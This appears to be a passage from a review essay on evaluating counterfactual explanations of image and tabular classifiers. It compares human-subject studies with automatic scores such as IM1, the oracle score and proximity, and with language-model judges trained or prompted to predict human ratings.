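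$$k(A,B)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\ell(A)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(B)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\ell(A)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\ell(B)\rVert}$$

By this measure, people's images were closer to the typical examples than those from any of the four methods, for both digits and sketches. When the classifier mistook a sketch of a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the searches made barely visible changes to a few pixels. When it mistook an unfinished pizza for a mushroom, people completed the pizza. Grad-Cos depends on the classifier being explained, so it is not an independent measure, but the drawings support the same conclusion.

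These results count against using pixel distance to score counterfactual images. On MNIST, it would rank people's corrections behind those of three of the four algorithms. IM1 does better on the digits, where people get the best score, but only by 0.02. On sketches, REVISE scores better than people on IM1, but it failed to produce a counterfactual for many of the images and was scored only on the rest. The averaging also makes IM1 harder to interpret here, because an average of 42 drawings has softer edges than any one of them and autoencoders may reconstruct it differently. Scoring each drawing separately and then averaging the scores would avoid this.

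Delaney and colleagues did not compute the oracle score, so we can only infer how it would have behaved. A second classifier would probably recognise most of the human corrections. But it might also accept the nearly invisible changes, because the original image already showed a 5. If the second classifier had classified that image correctly from the start, it would agree with any counterfactual that corrected the first classifier's mistake, however uninformative the change. The oracle score is therefore poorly suited to evaluating explanations of misclassifications.

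The same feature of the task limits what we can learn from the drawings about changing a 9 into a 4, because the students turned a poor 5 into a better 5 and never had to turn one digit into another. They were also asked to help the program, which gave them a good reason to draw a very clear digit. And they did not know how the classifier worked, so their drawings show their own idea of a 5, not the features the classifier had missed. Delaney and colleagues write that people "prefer" counterfactuals based on typical examples, but no participant chose between finished explanations or learned from them.

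### Learning to feed aliens

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) measures learning with an online game in which the player looks after a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, the player feeds the pack up to six leaves of each of five plants. A decision tree, a model made of if-then rules, predicts from this mix whether the pack grows or shrinks. After every second round, the player sees their last two choices and, for each, a counterfactual, which is a mix that would have produced a better result. Because the aliens are fictional, players have no prior knowledge of their diet that could affect the results.

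Players who saw counterfactuals did better than those who saw only their own past choices. When growth depended on three plants, no player without counterfactuals had a pack above the minimum of two by the last round, while the packs of players with counterfactuals grew on average. When growth depended on two plants, players without counterfactuals also made progress, but players with counterfactuals were ahead from the fifth round on. The experiments were small, with 39 and 43 players after exclusions, but the effects were large.

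In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer used the game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. A closest counterfactual was the smallest change to the player's mix that the model would reward. A computationally plausible one also had to produce a mix that occurred in the model's training data. The hidden rule was that leaves of plant 2 made the pack grow, but only if the mix also had either one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. The researchers expected the plausible mixes to teach players more by giving them a better picture of the data.

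The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed 74, of whom 40 saw the closest counterfactuals and 34 the plausible ones. Packs grew more in the group that saw the closest counterfactuals, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The difference was large by the final round (1.1 standard deviations). Both groups got faster at choosing, at about the same rate.

The survey after the game did not detect this difference. Average agreement that the feedback had helped was 3.70 in the closest group and 3.64 in the plausible group, and the gaps were similarly small for questions about whether players could use the feedback and whether it would help others. The survey did detect a larger difference in the experiments that compared counterfactuals with no explanation, where players with counterfactuals rated the feedback as clearly more helpful (3.70 against 1.79 with the harder rule).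 Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that it may still miss the smaller difference between two kinds of counterfactual.

Players also had to say which plants mattered, and the closest group had no advantage at this. When naming the relevant plants, it classified an average of 2.85 of the five correctly, against 3.21 for the plausible group and 2.5 for guessing. The two groups did not differ significantly, but only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing. The closest group, which had bigger packs, could therefore feed the aliens well without being able to state the rule. Warren and colleagues used a final test without feedback, but this game had none, so the players may partly have been copying the suggested mixes.

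The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The model's prediction could at most double the pack in each round, so a perfect player could go from 10 aliens to 640 in six rounds. Kuhl and colleagues later changed this growth rule in the experiments without plausible counterfactuals, because a few very successful players could dominate the average. Their influence would be greatest in the last rounds, where the difference appeared. The difference in round 11 was smaller (0.69 standard deviations), and its reported p-value of 0.012 would not be significant after correcting for tests of all 12 rounds. The researchers also excluded more people from the plausible group than from the closest group (16 against 10).

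A more basic limitation is that "plausible" may have meant little in this study. The researchers trained the model on a sample from a set that contained every possible mix in equal numbers. If the sample was random, no mix was more typical than any other, and the player could learn nothing from whether a mix was in the training data. In that case, the restriction mainly pushed the counterfactuals further from the player's own choice. On real data, where some combinations hardly ever occur, it would also rule out impossible suggestions, which might make counterfactuals more useful.

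The experiment still shows that counterfactuals closer to the training data are not necessarily more useful. A score for closeness to the training data would generally favour the plausible mixes, but players gained more from the mixes closest to the original, which a distance-based score would favour. These rankings are inferences from how the researchers built the counterfactuals, because they did not compare the scores with players' results.

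IM1 is harder to apply because it needs a source class and a target class, and this model predicts a growth rate. The mixes could be split into good and bad, with an autoencoder trained on each group, but because every combination is equally common, the autoencoders would have little to learn except the rule itself. The oracle score would need a similar adaptation, and its result can also only be inferred. A second model trained on another sample might reject some of the closest mixes, which tend to lie near the first model's thresholds. If so, the oracle score would favour the plausible mixes and predict the wrong result.

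### Large edits and small lessons

Delaney and colleagues found that people make large changes towards a typical example, while Kuhl and colleagues found that people do better with small changes. The participants had different tasks, so the results need not conflict. Delaney's students already knew what a 5 looks like and had to produce one, while Kuhl's players knew nothing about the diet and had to work out which of five plants mattered. Small changes help the players because they isolate one cause. If adding two leaves of one plant would have made the pack grow, the player knows which plant to focus on, whereas a mix that differs in all five plants leaves several possible causes.

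Distance also means something different for images. Adding rotor blades to a helicopter changes many pixels but only one part of the picture, whereas changing one plant in a list of five changes one number and one meaningful feature. Delaney and colleagues suggest that people do make minimal changes, but to meaning rather than pixels. If so, both studies support counterfactuals that change few meaningful features, and pixel distance is a poor way to count those features.

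Typical examples also differ from plausible ones. Delaney and colleagues used typical digits, chosen to represent their class, whereas the plausible mixes in the game only had to occur somewhere in the training data. Every mix was equally common in that data, so none was typical, and the game did not test whether typical examples help people to learn.

Kuhl and colleagues offer further explanations for their result. People may find a counterfactual more plausible when it resembles what actually happened, so the closest mixes may have seemed more plausible to players than those that counted as plausible under the formula. A near miss may also motivate people to try again, and a large difference from their own choice may be harder to process. The experiment can't separate these effects.

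Studies that teach people to recognise birds come closer to testing learning with images. They use a different form of counterfactual, which marks a region in each of two photographs to show that if the first bird's marked part looked like the second's, the classifier would be more likely to choose the second bird's species. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), learners who saw these regions identified 77.8% of birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for those who saw marked regions without the counterfactual and 71.1% for those who saw neither. Delaney and colleagues point out that only 26 people took part and that the differences were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

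*SCOUT* (2020) reports a larger effect. Learners who studied ten pairs of birds with only the counterfactual regions visible reached 95% accuracy, compared with 77% for those who saw whole photographs and 60% for those who saw random regions. These results fit the idea that a counterfactual teaches by isolating a difference, but the task tested learners' knowledge of two bird species, not their understanding of the classifier.

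*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) also relates a computed score to learning. The score, Same-KP, measures how often the two marked regions show the same part of the bird, so that a beak is compared with a beak. Learners did better with counterfactuals that scored higher. But the researchers chose images on which their method had a better Same-KP than competing methods, to make the difference larger. The result therefore supports the score when differences are large. These bird studies include no equivalent test for IM1 or the oracle score.

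### Finding out what a classifier uses

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether people understand the classifier, which teaching them about birds does not show. It used images whose features the researchers controlled. The images, called Two4Two, show two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. Colour, block shape, background and posture can vary independently of the legs.

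The researchers then planted two biases. When the position of the legs was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped to identify the animal. Block shape correlated with leg position only when the legs already identified the animal. Background and posture were unrelated to the animal. To check what the trained classifier had learned, they changed one feature at a time and recorded the classifier's output. Legs affected the output most, then colour, then shape.

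The classifier was an invertible network, so the researchers could make counterfactuals with nearly the same method as Hvilshøj and colleagues' ECINN. They moved an image's internal code in the direction of the classifier's weights, whereas ECINN moves it along the difference between two class averages. The longer the step, the more the image looks like the other animal.

Sixt and colleagues compared three displays. One showed rows of counterfactuals, each row changing a single image from one animal to the other. Another, the baseline, contained no explanation at all, just 50 ordinary images in five columns, sorted by how sure the classifier was of its answer. The last showed "concepts", regions that an algorithm had highlighted as belonging together. Participants, all with an academic degree, watched training videos and passed comprehension tests. They then said whether each of five features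 was relevant to the classifier. Of 240 who finished, the researchers analysed 192:

| Feature | Correct answer | Counterfactuals | Sorted images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
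| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted images, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Counterfactuals did help people notice the legs and the colour bias, which is hard to see. In a pilot study for *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier paper on these images, only 43% of 30 participants had found a colour bias with a simple display of examples. Many participants in the main study expected a relevant feature to fit every image, and most of them missed the colour bias.

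The counterfactuals lost this advantage on the background, which changed slightly along with the relevant features. Of the 21 participants who wrote that they had noticed this, 12 decided that the background was relevant. The background was scored as irrelevant, but the distinction is not clear-cut. Changing the background alone altered the classifier's decision for 2.6% of images, compared with 3.9% for shape, which counted as relevant, though only shape pushed the decisions in a consistent direction.

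Sixt and colleagues measured these changes with a separate network, trained on unbiased images to estimate each feature. Along a typical row of counterfactuals, leg position changed by 0.66, shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and the background by only 0.05. The Label Variation Score (LVS) is similar in that it also uses separate networks to find out what else changed. The background change was large enough to mislead some participants, although a person reading those numbers would probably conclude that the background was fine. Shape also changed more than colour, even though the classifier relied more on colour. A score of this type can reveal an unwanted change but not how people will interpret it.

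The researchers computed neither IM1 nor the oracle score, so the following are inferences. An oracle trained on these animals would probably accept nearly all the counterfactuals, because the legs visibly move from one position to the other. If so, the counterfactuals would get an almost perfect oracle score without clearly benefiting users overall. IM1 would probably be close to 1 whatever the image quality, as it was for faces, because the two animals look mostly alike.

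Distance scores do not explain the result either. Participants did almost as well with the sorted images, even though these were unrelated examples and not small changes to one another. Closeness to an original seems to have helped with the legs and colour, where a row shows the same animal with and without the feature, but participants could find most of what the classifier used without it.

Other researchers could also use the display of sorted images as a demanding baseline. Most of the studies of learning described above compare counterfactuals with no explanation or with another explanation, and a method can beat both without being better than a well-organised set of examples. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one new method with their baseline would cost about £1,400, using their published images, videos and questions.

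## Language models as stand-ins for human raters

Every new study with people takes time and money. Domnich and colleagues suggest collecting human ratings once and then training a large language model to predict them. Unlike IM1 and proximity, which are fixed formulas, the model would learn from rated examples what people like in an explanation.

### Predicting ratings of written counterfactuals

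Domnich and colleagues averaged their CounterEval ratings for each of the eight qualities in each of the 30 scenarios, put them all on a scale from 1 to 6, and sorted the averages into low, medium and high classes. This gave 240 items for a model to predict.

The extended version of the paper includes the prompts. Each one explains what a counterfactual explanation is, defines a single quality, tells the model to answer only "low", "medium" or "high", and then gives the scenario. In one scenario, a 31-year-old has an increased risk of diabetes. According to the counterfactual, lowering their glucose from 173 to 130 and raising their insulin from 160 to 181 would remove the increased risk. Defining all eight qualities in the prompt left average accuracy in a preliminary test unchanged at 54%, and adding two worked examples lowered it to 51%.

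The researchers tested the models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on 80% of the items. They divided the items in two ways. In the first, they held back six items per quality, so a model could train on a scenario's feasibility rating and then be tested on its trust rating. In the second, they held back all the ratings for six hand-picked scenarios, so only this division tests a fine-tuned model on new scenarios.

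| Model | Mixed scenarios, before | Mixed scenarios, after | New scenarios, before | New scenarios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 80% | 45% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 85% | 50% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 85% | 59% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 63% | not tuned | 58% | not tuned |

The often-quoted 85% comes from scenarios that the model had partly seen. People who like an explanation tend to rate it well on everything, so a model that has learned that a scenario scores badly on fairness can guess most of its other ratings. On new scenarios, Llama 3.1 8B scored 11 points lower and Llama 3 70B scored 4 points lower.

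Even the new scenarios were much like the earlier ones, because they came from the same survey and the researchers had written several variations on similar problems. The researchers tuned the training settings for each model and each division, but the paper describes no separate data for doing so. If they used the test items, the accuracies are somewhat too high.

### What a simple guess would score

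Domnich and colleagues compare their results with the 33% expected from random guessing. It would be fairer to compare them with the result of always guessing the most common class for each quality. They describe the three classes as balanced across the data set, but they can't be balanced within every quality. Average understandability, for example, ran from 3.92 to 5.58, so "low" should never occur for that quality.

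The paper doesn't give the class counts, but its means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how often always choosing the most common class would be right. Assuming the averages for each quality follow a bell curve, the estimate is about 68% if the classes divide at 2.5 and 4.5, and about 62% if they divide the scale into equal thirds. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers deliberately included very good and very bad scenarios, which leaves fewer in the middle.

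GPT-4's 63% may therefore be no better than this guess. The fine-tuned model's 81% probably is better, but it is based on only 48 items. The 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 92% even if those items were independent, which they are not, because they come from the same six scenarios. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are also several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

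On new scenarios, the fine-tuned Llama 3 70B was 88% accurate for satisfaction but only 67% for feasibility and 50% for trust, which was no better than before fine-tuning. Feasibility and trust were the qualities that best predicted people's satisfaction. The researchers think ratings of both are hard to predict because it is often unclear whether changing a category, such as a type of job, is realistic or would work.

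Domnich and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 70B separately on the ratings of four individuals, chosen from different groups of raters. Accuracy reached 87% to 90% for three of them and 66% for the fourth. Such fine-tuning might allow a model to imitate a particular expert, but the test used the mixed scenarios, and the researchers call the result tentative. They did not check how well one participant's ratings would have predicted another's.

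### Vision-language models as judges of images

An altered 9 needs a judge that can process images. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* uses GPT-4o, which accepts both images and text, as what it calls a "human-like" evaluator. The prompt supplies original and counterfactual images and asks for four scores from 1 to 10:

- whether the image convincingly shows the target attribute, such as a smile
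- whether everything irrelevant has stayed the same
- how close the image looks to the original
- whether it could pass for a real image from the data set

The final score is the average of the four. The paper's own method did best on seven of eight data sets, and the paper concludes that there is strong reason to believe the method's images are the most interpretable. But it reports no comparison between GPT-4o's scores and human ratings, so this conclusion depends on assuming that the two agree.

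The questions also favour images that have hardly changed. If GPT-4o answers them literally, an unaltered photograph should get 1 for showing the target attribute and 10 for each of the other three questions, an average of 7.75. The winning method averaged less than that on five of the eight data sets, so returning the original photograph would have scored higher on those five.

GPT-4o may score counterfactuals higher when they change the image less, and the results for changing the apparent age of celebrity faces are consistent with this. An older method, DiME, changed the classifier's decision for 95% of the images, compared with 63% for Jeanneret and colleagues' diffusion attack, but GPT-4o gave DiME an average score of 3.95 and the attack 5.76. The attack's images were much closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.045 against 0.169 for DiME. The attack also had the better FID but the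 worse sFID, which favours small edits less. DiME's images may simply look worse, but a score averaged over four questions can't separate that from a preference for small edits.

### Agreement with people in 2026

Vision-language models can agree fairly well with people when scoring images. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tests whether image generators can draw ordinary and counterfactual scenes from a description. Two people scored 1,000 of the images without seeing the vision-language models' scores. Agreement was measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa with the average of the two people's scores was 0.706 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.760 for Qwen3-VL. The two models agreed with each other about as well, at 0.716.

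This is encouraging for using language models to judge whether an altered 9 now shows a 4, since that also involves comparing an image with a description. But these scenes do not explain a classifier's decision, and nobody in the study rated whether an image was a good explanation.

The evidence on written counterfactuals is much worse. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5, each in its full version and three compressed ones. Each of the twelve models was asked to edit sentences so that its own classification of the text would change. Forty-eight people rated explanations, including these counterfactuals, for trustworthiness and coherence on a five-point scale, and three language models rated the same examples.

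Calculating the correlations between people and judges from the paper's twelve pairs of averages gives:

| Judge | Trustworthiness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.31 | −0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.30 | −0.29 |

The paper reports that none of the correlations with human ratings was significant. With twelve pairs, a correlation of −0.66 would be significant at the 5% level on its own, but not after correcting for six comparisons. No judge came close to reproducing the human ratings. The human raters agreed with one another reasonably well (an alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), so noise in their ratings probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

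Human raters gave the full models' counterfactuals an average of 3.90 for trustworthiness and the compressed models' 3.16. DeepSeek-R1's ratings went the other way, averaging 2.46 for the full models and 2.72 for the compressed ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language-model judges relied on surface features such as fluency and length. They also suggest that compression made only subtle differences, but the differences were not subtle to the human raters.

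When the same models rated ordinary written explanations, the trustworthiness scores of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B correlated at 0.86 with each other, but neither correlated significantly with people's scores. Checking whether the models agreed with each other would therefore not have revealed their mismatch with human ratings.

In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) put three of Domnich and colleagues' questions to both people and the same three judges. This is closer to the comparison needed for validation, but three participants and ten news articles are too few to settle much.

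The wording of the question may matter as much as the choice of judge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies explanations that language models give for denied requests. It uses an exact check of whether changing the facts named in an explanation would reverse the decision. When three judges were asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. But they rated an explanation that passed the check above one that failed only 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. When a judge called Luna was asked directly whether the change would reverse the decision, it ranked such pairs correctly 97% of the time.

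Luna's result is impressive, but it measures something other than agreement with people. Trust ratings like those in CounterEval record what people believe, so a judge that works out the correct answer will disagree with people who get it wrong. Researchers therefore need to decide whether they want to predict human opinion or find the correct answer. Where an exact check exists, they don't need a judge to find the correct answer.

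### The case for and against

The main argument for a model rater is that it learns from human judgements, which geometric scores leave out. Proximity gives the same value to two equally large changes even if one is impossible, while a model trained on feasibility ratings can distinguish them. A model also saves raters' time. Rating CounterEval's 30 scenarios took 206 people an average of 42 minutes each, or about 144 hours in total. A trained model can rate thousands more scenarios whenever a researcher changes a setting, which makes it suitable for tuning.

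The accuracy on satisfaction in new scenarios suggests that language models can stand in for human raters on material close to the training data. Domnich and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bona and colleagues, who replaced the participants in an earlier user study with seven language models and reproduced some of its conclusions. Partial reproduction is a problem for anyone who does not already know which conclusions will hold.

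A model that predicts human ratings perfectly will also reproduce their faults, such as high marks for empty explanations. One possible remedy is to give the model a task instead of asking it to rate explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicts how another model will answer altered questions, with and without that model's explanation. On one set of questions, explanations raised its accuracy from 44.5% to 58.6%. Most of the gain came from attempting more questions, since accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 73.3% to 76.8%. Even a clear gain would show only that the explanations helped GPT-4.1, and a person may need different help.

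Model raters may also be biased. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to rate the grammar, cohesiveness and fluency of counterfactual film reviews. Edits by Llama 2 averaged 3.14 out of 5, compared with 2.96 for edits by human experts. Llama 2 may write more smoothly, or GPT-3.5 may favour text that resembles its own. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* found almost no sign of judges favouring their own explanations, so any such bias may depend on the task.

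Domnich and colleagues warn that developers could optimise explanations for the model's ratings instead of for people. IM1 and the oracle score have the same weakness. They present their model as a complement to human evaluation. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) also finds that model judges are useful but cannot yet replace people.

### How to validate a model rater

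A convincing test would hold back whole scenarios, along with close variations on them, and use far more than six. A researcher would need roughly 90 independent scenarios for each quality to show reliably that a model with 81% accuracy beats a guess that is right 68% of the time. CounterEval is public, so newer models may have trained on its ratings, and a new test would need unpublished ratings.

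The test should also include counterfactuals from methods not used in the training data. Researchers mainly want to score new methods, and a model trained on the faults of old ones may miss new faults. For images, the test set should contain unaltered originals and adversarial examples, to check that the model doesn't rate a 9 with added speckles as a good 4. A model trained on loans and diabetes would need separate validation before anyone used it on digits. The results would apply only to the model version and prompt tested. For example, Luna's ability to identify working explanations from its quality ratings fell from 94% to 89% when the researchers no longer asked about the outcome first.

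Finally, the model needs a human comparison, because 81% could be better or worse than one person's success at predicting the rest. Suppose $\rho$ is the reliability of one person's ratings, and $r$ is the model's correlation with the average that a very large group would give. The model then predicts that average as well as a panel of $k$ people, where

$$k=\frac{r^2(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-r^2)}$$

If a model's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings and a single rater's reliability is 0.3, the model is about as accurate as the average of four raters. If the reliability is only 0.05, the same model is about as accurate as the average of 34. A correlation with human ratings is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the raters agree.

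Some of the disagreement among human raters is systematic. Domnich and colleagues found groups of people who rated nearly everything high or nearly everything low. A high rater and a low rater could rank the scenarios in the same order and still disagree on most of the three-class labels. Validation should therefore compare both rankings and labels, and report results for different groups of raters as well as the average.
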